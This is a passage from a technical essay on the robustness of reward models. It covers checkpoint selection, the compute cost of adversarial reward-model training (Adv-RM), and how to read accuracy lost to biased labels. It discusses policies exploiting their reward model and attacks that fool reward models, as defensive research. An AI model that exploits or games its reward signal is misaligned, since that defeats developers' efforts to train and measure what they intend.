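Developers usually save several versions of a reward model during training and keep the one that does best on a benchmark. Bukharin and colleagues evaluated each reward model every 10 steps, compared several learning rates, and selected checkpoints by their RewardBench scores. The reported 83.99% and 83.29% are also RewardBench scores, so this selection probably inflated both. It also favors checkpoints that do well on ordinary pairs, regardless of their robustness.

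In the string-edit experiment, a developer who picked the lowest held-out loss would have stopped at a weight of 1/2 and kept a model that two thirds of attacks could fool. Held-out loss does not measure resistance to attack, so it would not have shown why the stronger model is preferable. The same problem affects choices between methods. *BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for images and text, reports tests of two regularizers. One penalized scores that were not centered around zero, much like sum-to-zero regularization, and the other divided each score by the logarithm of the response's length to counter a preference for long answers. Length normalization alone brought no improvement in performance, and the final model uses neither regularizer. If performance here meant benchmark accuracy, the test could not have shown whether the regularizers made a policy exploit its reward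 model less, which is their intended benefit.

A better rule would keep every checkpoint whose accuracy is within sampling error of the best one, about a point on a benchmark with 2,000 prompts, and choose among them by the number of steps an attack needs or by a short policy training run. In the string-edit experiment, this rule would have selected the weight of 32. The rule depends on using a relevant attack, because a checkpoint chosen for its resistance to typos may be no better at resisting flattery.

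### The cost in computation

RLHF with two rounds of Adv-RM takes three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF, calculated from the training times that Bukharin and colleagues report. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes 32 A100 GPU-hours (4 hours on 8 GPUs), and training a policy on it takes 192 (12 hours on 16 GPUs), so ordinary RLHF takes 224. Each round of Adv-RM adds another 224, with 192 to train the adversary and 32 to retrain the reward model, so two rounds bring the total to 672.

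More than half of that total goes to the adversary. The total excludes the hours needed to train the second reward model that guides the adversary, so a developer without a suitable one would need somewhat more. It also covers only a policy run of ordinary length, so the longer training that Adv-RM makes possible would take additional hours.

Other methods need compute or data at different stages. Training a 3-billion-parameter reward model with Tamber and colleagues' combination took about 9 hours on four H100 processors and required no separately trained adversary, but testing one such model with their gradient-guided attack took another 24 hours on one processor. Crome needs a language model to write and check roughly 600,000 edited answers, and then trains on a larger dataset. HARVE needs the fewest resources, because it requires no gradient updates and uses only 157 pairs to find the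 directions it removes.

### Accuracy lost on biased labels

In the length example, ignoring length lowered accuracy by 8 points. Whether this is a real loss depends on why annotators chose the longer response in the pairs that the model couldn't judge. If longer answers in those pairs usually contained useful detail, the model has lost a valid clue. If the annotators were skimming and the two responses were equally likely to be better, length carried no information about quality. Both models would then pick the truly better response 74% of the time, and the 8 points would come only from reproducing the annotators' bias.

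A held-out set from the same annotators can show which pairs the reward model now gets wrong, but it can't distinguish these cases. In the example, ties that the model can't judge make up 40% of all pairs: 28% in which the longer response won and 12% in which the shorter one won. The model that uses length gets all of the first group right and none of the second, while the model that ignores it gets half of each right. If accuracy falls only on pairs the longer response won and rises on pairs the shorter one won, the reward model relies less on length. Careful reviewers would then have to judge a sample of the newly wrong pairs again to establish whether length was a proxy for a real difference between the responses.

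By this reasoning, some losses in the table are more worrying than others. Crome's 0.6-point loss on held-out UltraFeedback pairs could easily reflect some label bias, since the test labels come from the same source as the training labels. The 4.2 points that Wu and colleagues' model lost on Chat Hard are more troubling, because those pairs were chosen so that the worse answer would often look better. A model that merely stopped relying on appearance should have gained there. The 17-point loss of the model that Pathmanathan and Huang trained on new pairs alone is real, since no plausible label bias could account for a drop that large.
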